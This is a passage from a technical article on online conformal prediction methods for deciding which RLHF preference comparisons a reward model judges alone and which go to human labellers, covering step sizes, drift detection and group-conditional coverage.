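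A run of misses reaches the full length only if the reward model is unusually bad, giving the person's choice a probability below 0.002 by the end. If the model gives that choice a probability of 0.1 each time, the run ends after 23 misses. A run like that is plausible at the start of a round, for example if the policy has found a style of answer that the reward model rates highly but people dislike.

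Some methods do rule out runs of misses. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) proves that a modified update, with suitable settings, guarantees at least nine covered outcomes after every miss when the target miss rate is 10%. With two labels, if the next score can be anything between 0 and 1, only a set containing both labels is certain to cover the outcome, so the method must ask a person nine questions after each miss.

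### Where the misses fall

The long-run average also leaves open which comparisons have the misses, and here the arithmetic is less forgiving. Every empty set is a miss, no two-label set is, and the remaining misses are single-label sets with the wrong label. Therefore

error rate among single-label sets = (misses − empty sets) / single-label sets.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove the corresponding statement for probabilities. When the data are exchangeable, the error rate is the target minus the probability of an empty set, all divided by the probability of a single-label set. They report that several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for this rate. The version with counts follows from counting alone, so it holds for any sequence, drifting or not.

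If there are no empty sets, the long-run error rate among single-label sets is α divided by the share of sets that have a single label. Suppose 1,000 comparisons produce 100 misses, and 800 of the sets hold both labels while 200 hold one. All 100 misses must be among the 200, because a set with both labels can't miss. The method has met its 10% target, but half of the judgments the system made without a person were wrong. The adaptive update allows a margin of 201 misses either way, so if 2,000 of 10,000 sets had a single label, between about 40% and 60% of those 2,000 would be wrong.

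Whether empty sets appear depends mainly on how accurate the reward model is. At q = 0.5 the set contains only the model's predicted label, so the miss rate equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong more than 10% of the time, the adaptive update pushes q above 0.5, where two-label sets can appear but empty ones cannot. If it is wrong less often, q falls below 0.5, where empty sets can appear but two-label ones cannot. Reward models usually predict preference labels with far more than 10% error, so the case without empty sets is the relevant one. In that case, if the target is met exactly and at least one set holds both labels, the error rate among single-label sets must be above the target.

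An error rate of 50% among single-label sets requires a badly overconfident model. When the set is {A}, the model has given B a probability below 1 − q, which is at most 0.5. If its probabilities are accurate and q is 0.8, fewer than 20% of the single-label sets are wrong, and by the same formula more than half of all sets must hold a single label. But drift can make the probabilities inaccurate, and a developer who relies on their accuracy no longer has an assumption-free guarantee.

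A developer who wants at most 10% error among the judgments made without a person could choose a lower α. But this also changes the share of single-label sets, so the right value isn't obvious in advance. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest plotting the error rate against the share of rejected cases (those without a single-label set) for many values of α. On one small dataset with a nearest-neighbour method, no value of α brought the rejected share below about 60%. On a dataset of spam emails, very low error rates were possible, though perhaps only by rejecting more cases than a user would accept. Other methods set a separate coverage target for each set size.

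### How many comparisons need a person

If no sets are empty, the formula can be rearranged to show that the share of comparisons the system can judge alone is α divided by its error rate on them. That error rate can't fall below a certain level, because people disagree about which answer is better.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The best automated judge in the study, which scored both reports against criteria written for the question, matched the experts' majority choice in 65.7% of test pairs.

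If the system's predictions fail as often as two experts disagree, its error rate is 28.6%. With a 10% target error rate, it can act alone on 0.1 / 0.286 = 35% of comparisons and has to escalate the other 65%.

Disagreement varies a good deal with the material. Lv and colleagues kept the two best reports for each question, which makes the choice harder, and found more agreement on law than on the arts. In *TaP* (2025), which paired answers from two different language models, human annotators agreed on close to 80% of 300 pairs. People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. When the original preference was slight, they did so in 17 out of 29. The sample is small, and the scale allowed "about the same", so some of the changes may not be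 reversals. But the result suggests that even a reward model fitted to one person would face considerable noise.

| Source of the assumed error rate | Error rate among single-label sets | Judged without a person | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between people in *TaP* | about 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Disagreement between experts in Lv and colleagues | 28.6% | 35% | 65% |
| Changed answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 32.0% | 31% | 69% |
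| Errors of the best automated judge in Lv and colleagues | 34.3% | 29% | 71% |

These figures assume that the comparisons with single-label sets are no easier than the rest. A useful reward model should do better by acting on the clear cases and escalating the disputed ones. Accuracy could also exceed the 71.4% that Lv and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling. For example, if experts split 80 to 20 on every pair, two of them agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts the majority's choice matches about 80% of individual labels.

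Better prediction can reduce escalation only so far. Suppose experts choose independently, with 28.6% disagreement and a 10% target for misses. Even a model that knows exactly what fraction of experts would prefer A in each comparison then has to escalate at least 22% of comparisons. Escalation is lowest when experts are evenly split on every escalated comparison and about 13% of experts side with the minority on each of the others. The escalated comparisons then contribute 0.224 × 0.5 = 0.112 to the disagreement rate and the others contribute 0.776 × 2 × 0.129 × 0.871 = 0.174, for a total of 28.6%. The misses come to 0.776 × 0.129, or 10%. Any other pattern of disagreement with the same total requires more escalation.

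### How far real runs are from the worst case

One could reply that nobody would use the cheating method and that long runs of misses seem to be rare in practice. In both experiments by Gibbs and Candès, the miss rate in moving windows differed from 10% by about as much as chance alone would produce. *SPLICE* (2026), a method for filling gaps in time series, reports a similar result on its own data. Over a gap of 91 days, or 2,184 hourly steps, its bound allows the miss rate to be off by 4.6 percentage points, and the measured coverage was substantially closer to the target. The bound is questionable because *SPLICE* stops the working level from reaching its extremes, so the sum of the updates no longer counts every miss, but the measured coverage doesn't depend on the bound's proof.

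Each miss enlarges the next set, which makes another miss less likely. Gibbs and Candès argue that this effect alone would spread misses at least as evenly as independent coin tosses. But if the environment stays in a difficult state for a long time, misses can cluster before the method catches up.

Their analysis also covers the chance of a miss at a single step, which is close to coverage given the past. The gap here is the difference between that chance and α, and the ideal level is the working level at which the chance would be exactly 10% in the current state of the environment. The result is

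average squared gap ≤ L × [(1 + η)/η × average shift in the ideal level + η/2],

where L limits how sharply the chance of a miss responds to the level. Set L to 1, its value when the score quantiles are perfectly accurate, and keep the step size at 0.005. If the ideal level never moves, the typical gap is at most 5 percentage points. If it jumps by 0.1 once in 10,000 comparisons on average, the limit is 6.7 points, and if it does so once in 1,000 comparisons, 15 points. These are upper limits, and the actual gaps may be smaller.

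The result holds in the simplified setting mentioned earlier, where a hidden state changes at random and the scoring model is fixed. It also needs assumptions that the long-run guarantee does not. The hidden state must have stable long-run behaviour, the data must be independent given that state, and the method must have run long enough to get past its starting point. The chance of a miss must change gradually with the level, and each state needs a level at which that chance is exactly 10%. These conditions may be roughly right within one round of RLHF, while the policy and reward model are frozen and the labellers stay the same. They fail at the start of the next round, when the ideal level may jump and the system has the fewest labels for learning the new one.

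Even when all of these assumptions hold, the reply does not apply to the error rate among single-label sets. The numbers of misses, empty sets and single-label sets determine that rate, whether the run is calm or adversarial.

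## How fast the threshold should move

The step size η determines how many misses it takes for the threshold q to follow a change in the data. Suppose a new round raises by 0.1 the threshold at which the next comparison has exactly a 10% chance of a miss. The net rise in q is η times the number of misses beyond what the target allows, so q needs 0.1/η surplus misses to climb by 0.1. That is 20 surplus misses with the example step size of 0.005, 2 with 0.05, and 200 with 0.0005.

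Large steps also have a drawback when the data are stable. Every outcome moves q, even when q is exactly right, so the chance of a miss keeps fluctuating around 10%. To quantify both drawbacks, assume that this chance rises by one percentage point whenever q falls by 0.01. Each update then closes, on average, a fraction η of the gap to 10%, while random outcomes reopen it. On stable data, these effects balance when the chance of a miss has a variance of α(1 − α)η/2.

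| Step size | Surplus misses needed to raise q by 0.1 | Comparisons needed to halve a gap | Typical error in the chance of a miss on stable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 200 | 1,386 | 0.5 points |
| 0.005 | 20 | 138 | 1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 2 | 14 | 4.7 points |

Since it takes nine decreases to cancel one increase, the update also lowers q more slowly than it raises it. If labels become easier to predict, the system keeps asking people unnecessary questions for some time.

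In 2021, Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of 0.005 by trial and error. It kept the working level fairly steady while still letting it follow the shifts in their data. Larger steps also protected against those shifts, but very small ones gave nearly the same results as a fixed level.

### The best step under a hidden Markov model

The same trade-off appears in their bound on the average squared gap when a hidden state changes randomly (a hidden Markov model). If D is the average distance that the ideal level moves from one comparison to the next, the bound is the sum of two terms. The first, L × D × (1 + η)/η, comes from lagging behind and falls as η grows. The second, L × η/2, comes from jumping around and rises with η.

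The bound comes from tracking the squared distance between the working level and the ideal one. When the chance of a miss differs from its target, an update reduces this squared distance on average by at least 2η/L times the square of that difference. The randomness of the outcome adds at most η². A move of the ideal level by d adds at most 2(1 + η)d, because neither level can be far outside the range from 0 to 1. In the long run the squared distance neither grows nor shrinks on average, so the reductions cannot exceed the additions. Dividing by 2η/L gives the bound.

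The bound is smallest when the step size η is √(2D), so quadrupling the drift D only doubles the best step. If the ideal level jumps by 0.1 once in 10,000 comparisons, D is 0.00001 and the best step is 0.0045, close to the 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès found by trial. If it jumps by 0.1 once in 1,000 comparisons, the best step is 0.014. With L = 1, that step limits the typical gap to 11.9 percentage points, compared with 15 for a step of 0.005.

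Gibbs and Candès do not offer this as a recipe, since nobody knows the total movement D in advance. The bound also depends on the movement only through D. One jump of 0.1 and a hundred moves of 0.001 give the same D, although the update can recover from the single jump and then has a long period without movement.

### Running several step sizes at once

Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, let the data choose the step. Their method, dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), does the following for each comparison:

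1. Eight copies of the adaptive update each propose a working level. Their step sizes double from 0.001 to 0.128.
2. The method forms the prediction set from a weighted average of the eight levels.
3. Once the label arrives, the method computes each copy's pinball loss and multiplies the copy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where λ sets how strongly losses count.
4. It redistributes a small fraction of the total weight equally among the copies, and each copy updates its own level.

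For stretches of 500 comparisons and a 10% target, the suggested settings are λ = 2.76 and a redistributed fraction of 0.001. If one copy has the right level and another is off by 0.1, the second copy's loss is higher by 0.005 per comparison on average, under the straight-line assumption above. After 100 comparisons, its weight relative to the first has therefore fallen by a factor of about four. Without the redistribution, a copy that did badly for a long time would have so little weight that it could not recover when conditions began to suit it.

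The theorem covers every stretch of a chosen length n. In each one, DtACI's average loss exceeds that of the moving ideal levels by at most the order of

√(log n / n) + √(total movement of the ideal level / n).

This result doesn't require a hidden Markov model, and the developer may refit the reward model at any time. But deriving a coverage result from it requires assuming that the distribution of scores is smooth enough and has no gaps.

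DtACI lacks the exact long-run guarantee because its weights keep changing, so the movements of the combined level no longer add up to a count of its misses. Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches the target if λ and the redistributed fraction both shrink to zero. They advise against shrinking them unless the amount of drift is known to be steady, because doing so makes old data count for more. With constant settings, they found a bias too small to matter in their examples. Their theorem does not guarantee that the bias stays small, since one term of its bound is above 100,000 for the settings given here, and a miss rate cannot be above 1.

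The simulations used to test DtACI drew outcomes from a normal distribution whose mean stayed constant, drifted smoothly or jumped. In the last case, the jumps were small at first, then 20 times as large, then small again. DtACI did slightly worse than its competitors when the mean was constant, but better when it jumped. AgACI, an older method, also combines several step sizes but weights old and recent losses equally. It was slow to raise its average step size when the large jumps began and never lowered it after they ended. Iterated RLHF may have a similar mix of small and large jumps, since some refits change the reward model much more than others.

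The developer still has to tune DtACI for a particular length of stretch. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removes this choice. Its method bounds regret, the excess loss over the best single threshold in hindsight, for stretches of all lengths at once. Over a stretch of k comparisons, regret is at most of order √k, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average excess loss per comparison shrinks like 1/√k.

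Their method starts a new copy of an update at every comparison and runs each copy for a limited time. In the simplest version, a copy lasts for as many comparisons as the largest power of two that divides its starting time. A copy that starts at comparison 7 lasts for one comparison, one that starts at 12 lasts for four, and one that starts at 8 lasts for eight. Short and long memories are therefore always available, yet no more than 13 copies are active at once during the first 10,000 comparisons. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), a guide to a software package for these methods, explains that DtACI's copies have different step sizes and can always contribute, whereas the copies in this method share one setting and have weight only during part of the sequence.

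Each copy starts with a large step and shrinks it as outcomes accumulate. For scores between 0 and 1, the first update moves the copy's threshold by 0.58, but the copy's weight starts at zero and grows only if its loss is lower than the combined threshold's. With 10% misses, the step is still about 0.03 after 4,096 comparisons, six times the step in the running example, so the method strongly favors quick adaptation.

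A regret bound rules out the cheating method that alternates between full and empty sets, because that method's loss is far above that of a good fixed threshold. But without further assumptions, neither low regret nor correct coverage implies the other, so Bhatnagar and colleagues prove approximate coverage separately. In their tests on time series and on images under distribution shift, coverage in short windows was better and prediction sets were smaller than with earlier methods.

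### Letting the steps shrink

If the data are stable, the threshold doesn't need to keep jumping. In their 2024 paper on decaying step sizes, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with a fixed step it never settles down. Even with independent data from one distribution and a fixed score function, coverage given the past returns to both 0% and 100% infinitely often. This result is about the very long run. In the straight-line example with a right threshold of 0.9, q would need at least 1,800 comparisons in a row without a miss to fall to zero at a step of 0.005, so the ordinary fluctuation of 1.5 points matters far more.

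If the steps shrink over time, q can settle at the right threshold. The steps must have an infinite sum, so that q can move any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the random movements die out. Steps proportional to t^(−0.6), where t counts the comparisons so far, meet both conditions. If the developer retrains the scoring model, q still converges as long as the score function also converges. A reward model that changes substantially in every round does not meet this condition.

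The long-run guarantee survives in a weaker form. For steps that never increase,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (1 + first step) / (latest step × T).

With a step of exactly t^(−0.6), the limit on average coverage error after 10,000 comparisons is 5.0 percentage points, compared with 2.01 for a constant step of 0.005. By then the step has shrunk to 0.004. After a million comparisons it is 0.00025, so the update needs about 2,800 comparisons to halve a gap.

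Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the bound to arbitrary sequences of steps, so a developer can return to a large step after a suspected shift. Regular resets, however, weaken the long-run guarantee. If every round has 10,000 comparisons and restarts the schedule, the miss rate in each round is within 5.0 percentage points of the target, but the guarantee for all rounds together is no better, however many there are. For the overall gap to shrink to zero, resets must become rarer relative to the number of comparisons. By comparison, a constant step of 0.005 guarantees a gap of at most 0.13 points after 15 such rounds.

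### Adding forecasts and recomputing old scores

Conformal PID control, from the 2023 paper on time series by Angelopoulos and colleagues, keeps the adaptive update and adds two corrections. The name comes from the proportional, integral and derivative controllers of engineering. The proportional part is the ordinary update. The integral part responds to the running surplus of misses, and the last part is a forecast of where the next score will fall. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) writes the integral correction as

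K × tan(surplus × log t / (t × C)),

where K and C are constants that the developer chooses. The correction is small near zero and becomes infinite when the expression in brackets reaches π/2, at which point the prediction set must hold both labels. With C = 0.1, this happens at comparison 10,000 if the surplus reaches about 171 misses. Half that surplus adds exactly K to the threshold.

According to *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025), the proportional part needs only bounded scores to achieve long-run coverage. That paper omits the forecast because its underlying model already learns from incoming data. A reward model frozen within a round cannot do this, so a forecast might help if the drift is predictable, for example if labellers become less reliable toward the end of each session. A forecast helps less with the jump to a new policy, which has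 no regular pattern to learn from.

In practice the method also scales its step to the range of recent scores, as *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* describes. If a refitted reward model gives every answer a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the scores span only 0.2 and the step shrinks to at most a fifth of its nominal size. The smaller step is sensible because the same movement of q would now change many more prediction sets. But the developer still has to choose the constants, and they affect how the method reacts to a sudden change. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* therefore combines several controllers, much as DtACI combines step sizes.

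Adaptation can also be slow because the original level form sets the threshold from past scores, many of which may come from an outdated model. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* recomputes all of these scores whenever a new data point arrives. The method compares each past outcome with the prediction of a model fitted to all the other data points, which avoids judging a model on its own training data.

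Refitting the model once for every past outcome would be too slow. For linear smoothers, whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, there is a shortcut:

error without point i = ordinary error at point i / (1 − influence of point i on its own prediction).

If the ordinary error is 0.4 and the point has an influence of 0.2 on its own prediction, the corrected error is 0.4 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. This shortcut and an efficient way of updating the model together reduce the work at each step from the order of n⁴ to n², where n is the number of past points in use. The resulting intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods. The shortcut does not work for a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, because its predictions are not weighted sums of the labels. A developer could rescore old comparisons with the newest reward model, but only those it has not trained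 on.

### Testing for drift and starting again

Liang and colleagues abandon small steps altogether. Their method, DriftOCP, holds the threshold constant for a block of comparisons and starts again when a test finds drift:

1. The blocks contain 3, 9, 27 comparisons and so on, each three times as many as the last.
2. At the end of a block, the method picks the next threshold so that as close as possible to a tenth of that block's scores lie above it.
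3. After every outcome, the method looks back from the present to each earlier point in the current block. For the n comparisons since that point, it calculates |misses − 0.1n| / √n.
4. If any of these values exceeds a detection limit, the method declares drift. It keeps the current threshold for the moment and begins again with a block of three.

Dividing by √n allows for chance, since the number of misses in n stable comparisons typically varies by 0.3√n. Counting misses from many starting points catches drift that a single total can hide. If a block has too few misses in its first half and too many in its second, its total looks normal, but a count starting at the midpoint reveals the excess.

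With a detection limit of 1.5 (five standard deviations on stable data), the test would typically detect a jump in the miss rate from 10% to 25% after about 100 comparisons. The proof uses a much higher limit, 24 × √(log 4t), where t is the time at which the block starts. At that limit, the test cannot detect anything during the first 9,840 comparisons, even if every outcome is a miss. In the next block, detection would take about 7,500 misses in a row. The threshold still changes at the end of each block, but to make the test useful at this scale, a developer has to lower the limit, and the theorem does not cover the test with a lower limit.

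Liang and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, DriftOCP's cumulative error after T comparisons is at most of order

- √((N + 1)T) if the score distribution changes abruptly N times and is otherwise constant
- √T + K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) if it drifts smoothly by a total of K.

K is the sum of the changes between consecutive score distributions, where each change is the largest difference, across all values, in the share of scores below that value.

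Both rates can be derived from simple error estimates. Estimating a threshold from m stable scores leaves an error of order 1/√m, so the cumulative error over a stable stretch of m comparisons is of order √m. If N changes divide the T comparisons into N + 1 equal stretches, the total is (N + 1) × √(T/(N + 1)), which is the first rate. With smooth drift, scores that are m comparisons old add an error of about Km/T. This equals the estimation error when m = (T/K)^(2/3), and summing over T comparisons gives the second rate, K^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

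If we ignore constants and logarithms, 15 rounds of 10,000 comparisons with an abrupt change between rounds give a total gap of √(15 × 150,000) = 1,500, which averages one percentage point per comparison. If each change has size 0.1 but happens gradually, with the drift spread evenly over time, K is 1.4 and the same calculation gives an average gap of about 2.4 points. The best memory length is then about 2,300 comparisons.

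Liang and colleagues also prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can achieve better worst-case rates. But the theorem requires independent data and a score function trained on separate data. A second version of the algorithm allows the scoring model to be updated as data arrive if its fitting procedure is stable, but it still assumes independence, which is doubtful across rounds of RLHF. DriftOCP also has no guarantee for arbitrary sequences, so a developer who doubts these assumptions has no guaranteed limit on the number of misses.

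### The price of a tight average

A constant step has that fallback but never stops fluctuating. Gui and colleagues work out how much of the fluctuation is unavoidable. They require that, on every sequence and at every time T,

|share of misses − α| ≤ κ × T^(−β),

where κ is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. A larger β means a tighter constraint. At β = 1 the surplus of misses can never exceed a constant, as with the adaptive update at a fixed step. At β = 1/2 it may grow in proportion to √T.

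The constraint conflicts with good predictions because chance alone produces a surplus of misses. If every comparison has exactly a 10% chance of a miss, independently of the others, the surplus after T comparisons is typically about 0.3√T, or 30 misses after 10,000 comparisons and 150 after 250,000. A constraint with β above 1/2 eventually allows less than this, so even a method that knows the right threshold must repeatedly depart from it to correct for chance.

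Gui and colleagues prove that, on stable data, the smallest cumulative error any method can guarantee under the constraint is of order T^max(1/2, β). The 1/2 comes from having to learn the right threshold from data, which is necessary even without the constraint. The constraint therefore worsens the rate only when β exceeds 1/2, where the rate becomes T^β.

The adaptive update meets the constraint if its step size at comparison t is proportional to t^(−(1−β)), but it accumulates more error than necessary. Its threshold fluctuates in proportion to the square root of the step size, so comparison t adds an error of order t^(−(1−β)/2). The total error over T comparisons is of order T^((1+β)/2).

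| β | Unavoidable error | Adaptive update | Growth with ten times as many comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | T^0.5 | T^0.65 | 3.2 times against 4.5 times |
| 0.5 | T^0.5 | T^0.75 | 3.2 times against 5.6 times |
| 0.7 | T^0.7 | T^0.85 | 5.0 times against 7.1 times |
| 1 | T | T | 10 times for both |

In the last row the two rates agree. Any method with a constant limit on its surplus, including the adaptive update, therefore has an error that grows in proportion to T in the worst case. The size of the error can still differ greatly. In the running example the limit is 201 misses. A method with exactly the right threshold would take about 450,000 comparisons on average to reach a surplus or shortfall of that size by chance, and would need no correction until then, whereas the adaptive update with a step of 0.005 moves the threshold after every outcome.

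**The truncation rule** attains the optimal rate by intervening only when it has to. It begins with the set from ordinary split conformal prediction, recalculated from all past scores, and then checks the running surplus:

- If a miss now would push the surplus above κ × t^(1−β), the method returns both labels, which rules out a miss.
- If an outcome without a miss would push it below −κ × t^(1−β), the method returns the empty set, which forces one.
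- Otherwise it leaves the set unchanged.

With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the limits at comparison 10,000 are 50 and −50. If the surplus is 49.5, a miss would raise it to 50.4, so the method returns {A, B}. If the surplus is −49.95, a comparison without a miss would lower it to −50.05, so the method returns the empty set.

In a forced miss, the system discards the model's prediction only because there have been too few misses, even if the model is certain of the answer. With preference labels the damage is limited, because an empty set goes to a person just as a two-label set does. A developer who only wants to avoid too many misses can drop the lower limit. Gui and colleagues also treat constraints with different upper and lower limits, where the looser limit determines the order of the unavoidable error. Without a lower limit, that error returns to order √T, however tight the upper limit is.

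The simulations used 500 sequences of 250,000 independent data points, with a fixed score that was equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the truncation rule almost never changed the split conformal set. At β = 0.5 and 0.7, the loss from its interventions grew roughly as the theory predicts. Another comparison tested the truncated split conformal method against the adaptive update, with κ = 2 and the same guarantee for both. The adaptive update accumulated error faster for all three values of β, even though it started at the right threshold and the split conformal method had to learn it.

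These results are for stable data, where using all past scores helps. After a jump, a threshold calculated from all past scores would lag badly. If 50,000 old comparisons precede a round of 10,000, five sixths of the scores are out of date even at the end of the round. The truncation rule could start from DriftOCP's sets and would still satisfy the constraint on every sequence. This combination has not been proven to stay accurate under drift, and Gui and colleagues list the general problem as open.

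### Choosing a step for preference labels

A developer of a language model has one advantage over someone forecasting share prices. The policy and the reward model change between rounds, so the developer knows when the largest jumps are likely. Suppose that the right threshold jumps by J at the start of each round, then stays put for N labelled comparisons. Under the straight-line assumption from the beginning of this section,

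average squared gap ≈ J² / (2ηN) + α(1 − α)η/2,

and the best step is J / √(α(1 − α)N), or J / (0.3√N) for a 10% target.

For a jump J of 0.15, this gives a best step of 0.005 when each round has 10,000 labelled comparisons and 0.016 when each has 1,000. The 2021 formula gives similar values, 0.0055 and 0.017. A developer can estimate J from how far q moved after earlier refits. The estimate can be rough, because doubling or halving the best step increases the typical gap by only about 12%.

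This insensitivity weakens the case for the more complicated methods if successive rounds are similar. DtACI is more attractive if some refits barely move the right threshold and others move it a lot, but it lacks the exact limit on misses. DriftOCP has to detect a change and then estimate a new threshold, which is difficult with only a few hundred comparisons in a round.

No step size prevents surplus misses at the start of a round. With η = 0.005, an upward jump of 0.15 takes 30 surplus misses to correct, and if q is above 0.5, the system acts against the labeller's preference in each of those misses. The developer can instead raise q by hand before the round begins. An increase from 0.7 to 0.9 makes the system ask people about many more comparisons at first, and if the old threshold was still right, q needs at least 400 comparisons to come back down. The upper limit on surplus misses still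 holds, because each manual increase of 0.2 lowers the final count by 40 misses relative to the target. Over 15 rounds, the share of misses would end up somewhat below 10%, and people would make more of the judgments.

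## Coverage within groups of judgments

A round can have a miss rate of 10% overall and a much higher rate for one kind of prompt. Suppose a round has 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 misses, and 500 of the comparisons involve medical prompts. If 200 of the misses are among those 500, the miss rate is 40% for medical prompts and 8.4% for the rest.

The same can happen with a language that rarely appears in the reward model's training data, or with a pool of labellers who read the instructions differently from the rest. Scores in such a group are higher than elsewhere, so the group needs a higher threshold, but the majority of comparisons determine where a shared q settles. A developer may therefore want the 10% target to hold separately for medical prompts, for each language and for each labeller pool, which is called group-conditional coverage. This is a weaker requirement than a 10% chance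 of a miss in every individual case, which no method can guarantee without further assumptions.

### One threshold per group, and the cost of rarity

If no comparison belongs to more than one group, the developer can run a separate copy of the adaptive update for each group. Each copy uses only its own group's comparisons, so the same proof gives it the long-run guarantee, whatever the data. With a step size of 0.005, the miss rate in a group is within 201/n of the target, where n is the number of labelled comparisons in that group.

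| Labelled comparisons in the group | Margin with η = 0.005 | Margin with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | none (the bound exceeds 100 points) | 22 points |
| 110 | none | 10 points |
| 1,100 | 18.3 points | 1 point |
| 2,010 | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| 20,100 | 1 point | 0.05 points |

With 50 comparisons and the smaller step, the bound guarantees nothing, even if the starting point is known. From q = 0.7, it limits the surplus to 60.9 misses, but the surplus would be only 45 if all 50 comparisons were misses. Guaranteeing a margin of 10 points takes 2,010 comparisons, or 41 rounds if each has 50 medical comparisons. For reference, Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of their model in under two years.

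A step of 0.1 reduces the constant from 201 to 1.1/0.1 = 11. From q = 0.7, the surplus is then at most 3.9 misses, so 50 comparisons can include no more than eight misses. This guarantee is useful for such a small group, and the limit is not far above what chance would produce. If every comparison had exactly a 10% chance of a miss, the miss rate among 50 would still typically vary by 4.2 percentage points.

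The larger step makes the threshold unsteady, because each miss now raises q by 0.09. Suppose 0.75 is the right threshold and the model gives A a probability of 0.8, so the system acts on A. After one miss, q is 0.84, and the system would instead ask a person about any such comparison among the next four. Whether a person sees a medical question then depends heavily on whether a miss came just before it. Under the straight-line assumption used earlier for step sizes, the chance of a miss on stable data typically differs from 10% by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for a step of 0.005.

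A step of 1 would tighten the bound further, to 2/n. But a miss at q = 0.7 would raise the threshold to 1.6, and the next seven sets would contain both labels regardless of the model's prediction. This is close to the cheating cycle of nine full sets and one empty one. Past some point, a larger step improves the guarantee for a small group mainly by producing sets that don't depend on the reward model.

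### Groups that overlap

In practice, groups overlap. A medical prompt in Spanish belongs to a topic and to a language, and its labeller belongs to a pool. The developer could treat each combination as a separate group, but five topics, ten languages and four pools make 200 combinations. If 10,000 comparisons are spread evenly, each combination gets 50, a sample size at which the bound was vacuous.

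Ramalingam and colleagues avoid this with a multi-group version of the adaptive update. Each group has its own offset, and the threshold for a comparison is the sum of the offsets of all the groups it belongs to. After the outcome is observed, each of those offsets changes by η × (miss − α), and the others stay the same.

Suppose the offsets are 0.6 for all comparisons, 0.1 for medical prompts and 0.05 for Spanish prompts. The threshold for a Spanish medical prompt is their sum, 0.75. After a miss on this prompt, each offset rises by 0.0045. The next threshold is 0.7635 for a Spanish medical prompt or 0.6045 for an English prompt about cooking. The shared offset also helps rare groups, because their thresholds start near the general level and need only a correction.

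The link to coverage is the same sum as before. A group's offset moves only when that group comes up, so

final offset − starting offset = η × (misses in the group − α × comparisons in the group).

If the offset stays small, the group's miss rate must be close to the target, but it is difficult to show that the offset stays small. A single threshold cannot move far outside the range of the scores. Here only the sums of the offsets have to stay near that range, so one offset could rise while another falls.

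Ramalingam and colleagues bound the sum of the squared offsets instead. A miss is possible only if q is below 1, and an outcome without a miss only if q is at least 0. With k groups and a 10% target, no update can therefore add more than 0.81η²k + 1.8η to that sum. If all offsets start at zero, it follows that after T comparisons

surplus or shortfall of misses in any group ≤ √(T × (0.81k + 1.8/η)).

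For 20 groups and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about 1,940 misses with a step of 0.005 and 424 with a step of 1. Even a bound of 424 allows coverage in a group of 500 comparisons to be off by 85 percentage points, whereas a separate threshold for that group with a step of 0.005 would limit the error to 40 points. The bound also grows with the total number of comparisons, including those outside the group. Coverage in a group that keeps a fixed share of the data approaches its target, but only at a rate of 1/√T.

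Ramalingam and colleagues prove that growth of order √T can occur if group membership can be fractional. For ordinary yes-or-no membership, they conjecture a much better bound, perhaps one that doesn't depend on T.

### Gradient equilibrium

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, independently reached much the same generalization from a broader starting point. A sequence of parameters is in gradient equilibrium if the average slope of the losses, measured at the parameters used, tends to zero. The slope of the pinball loss is α − miss, so its average is zero exactly when the miss rate equals the target. Other losses give other properties, such as squared error, for which the average prediction error tends to zero.

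Gradient descent with a constant step reaches equilibrium whenever its parameters grow more slowly than T, by the same sum as in the coverage proof. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show why several dimensions are harder than one. If every step is at right angles to the line from the origin to the current point, the squared distance from the origin grows by a fixed amount each time, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the distance grows in proportion to √T. This can't happen in one dimension, where there is no perpendicular direction. For groups that don't overlap, the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems and the faster rate of 1/n returns. They prove this for removing bias from predictions within groups, but the problem separates in the same way when each group has its own threshold.

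One of their applications uses preference data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from pairs of language models. Each model has an Elo rating, and the same σ function as in the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two ratings into a predicted win probability. Each comparison updates both models' ratings. In the long run, every model's average predicted win rate matches its actual one, but this guarantee does not limit how often a prediction set misses.

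### Conditioning on the threshold as well

A method can achieve 90% coverage in every group trivially, by outputting nine full sets for every empty one. Bastani and colleagues therefore require 90% coverage at each level of the threshold within each group, which they call multivalid coverage. A method that alternates between q = 1 and q = 0 fails this requirement because it never misses at q = 1 and always misses at q = 0.

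Their algorithm, MVP, divides the range from 0 to 1 into buckets, 40 in most of their experiments, and keeps a record of misses for each combination of group and bucket. For each new comparison it does the following:

1. For every bucket, it adds up an imbalance over the groups that the comparison belongs to. The imbalance is positive if there have been too few misses and negative if there have been too many.
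2. If all buckets have had too few misses, it sets q = 0. If all have had too many, it sets q = 1.
3. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring buckets with opposite signs and picks a threshold on one side or the other of their shared boundary at random. The probabilities make the two imbalances cancel on average.

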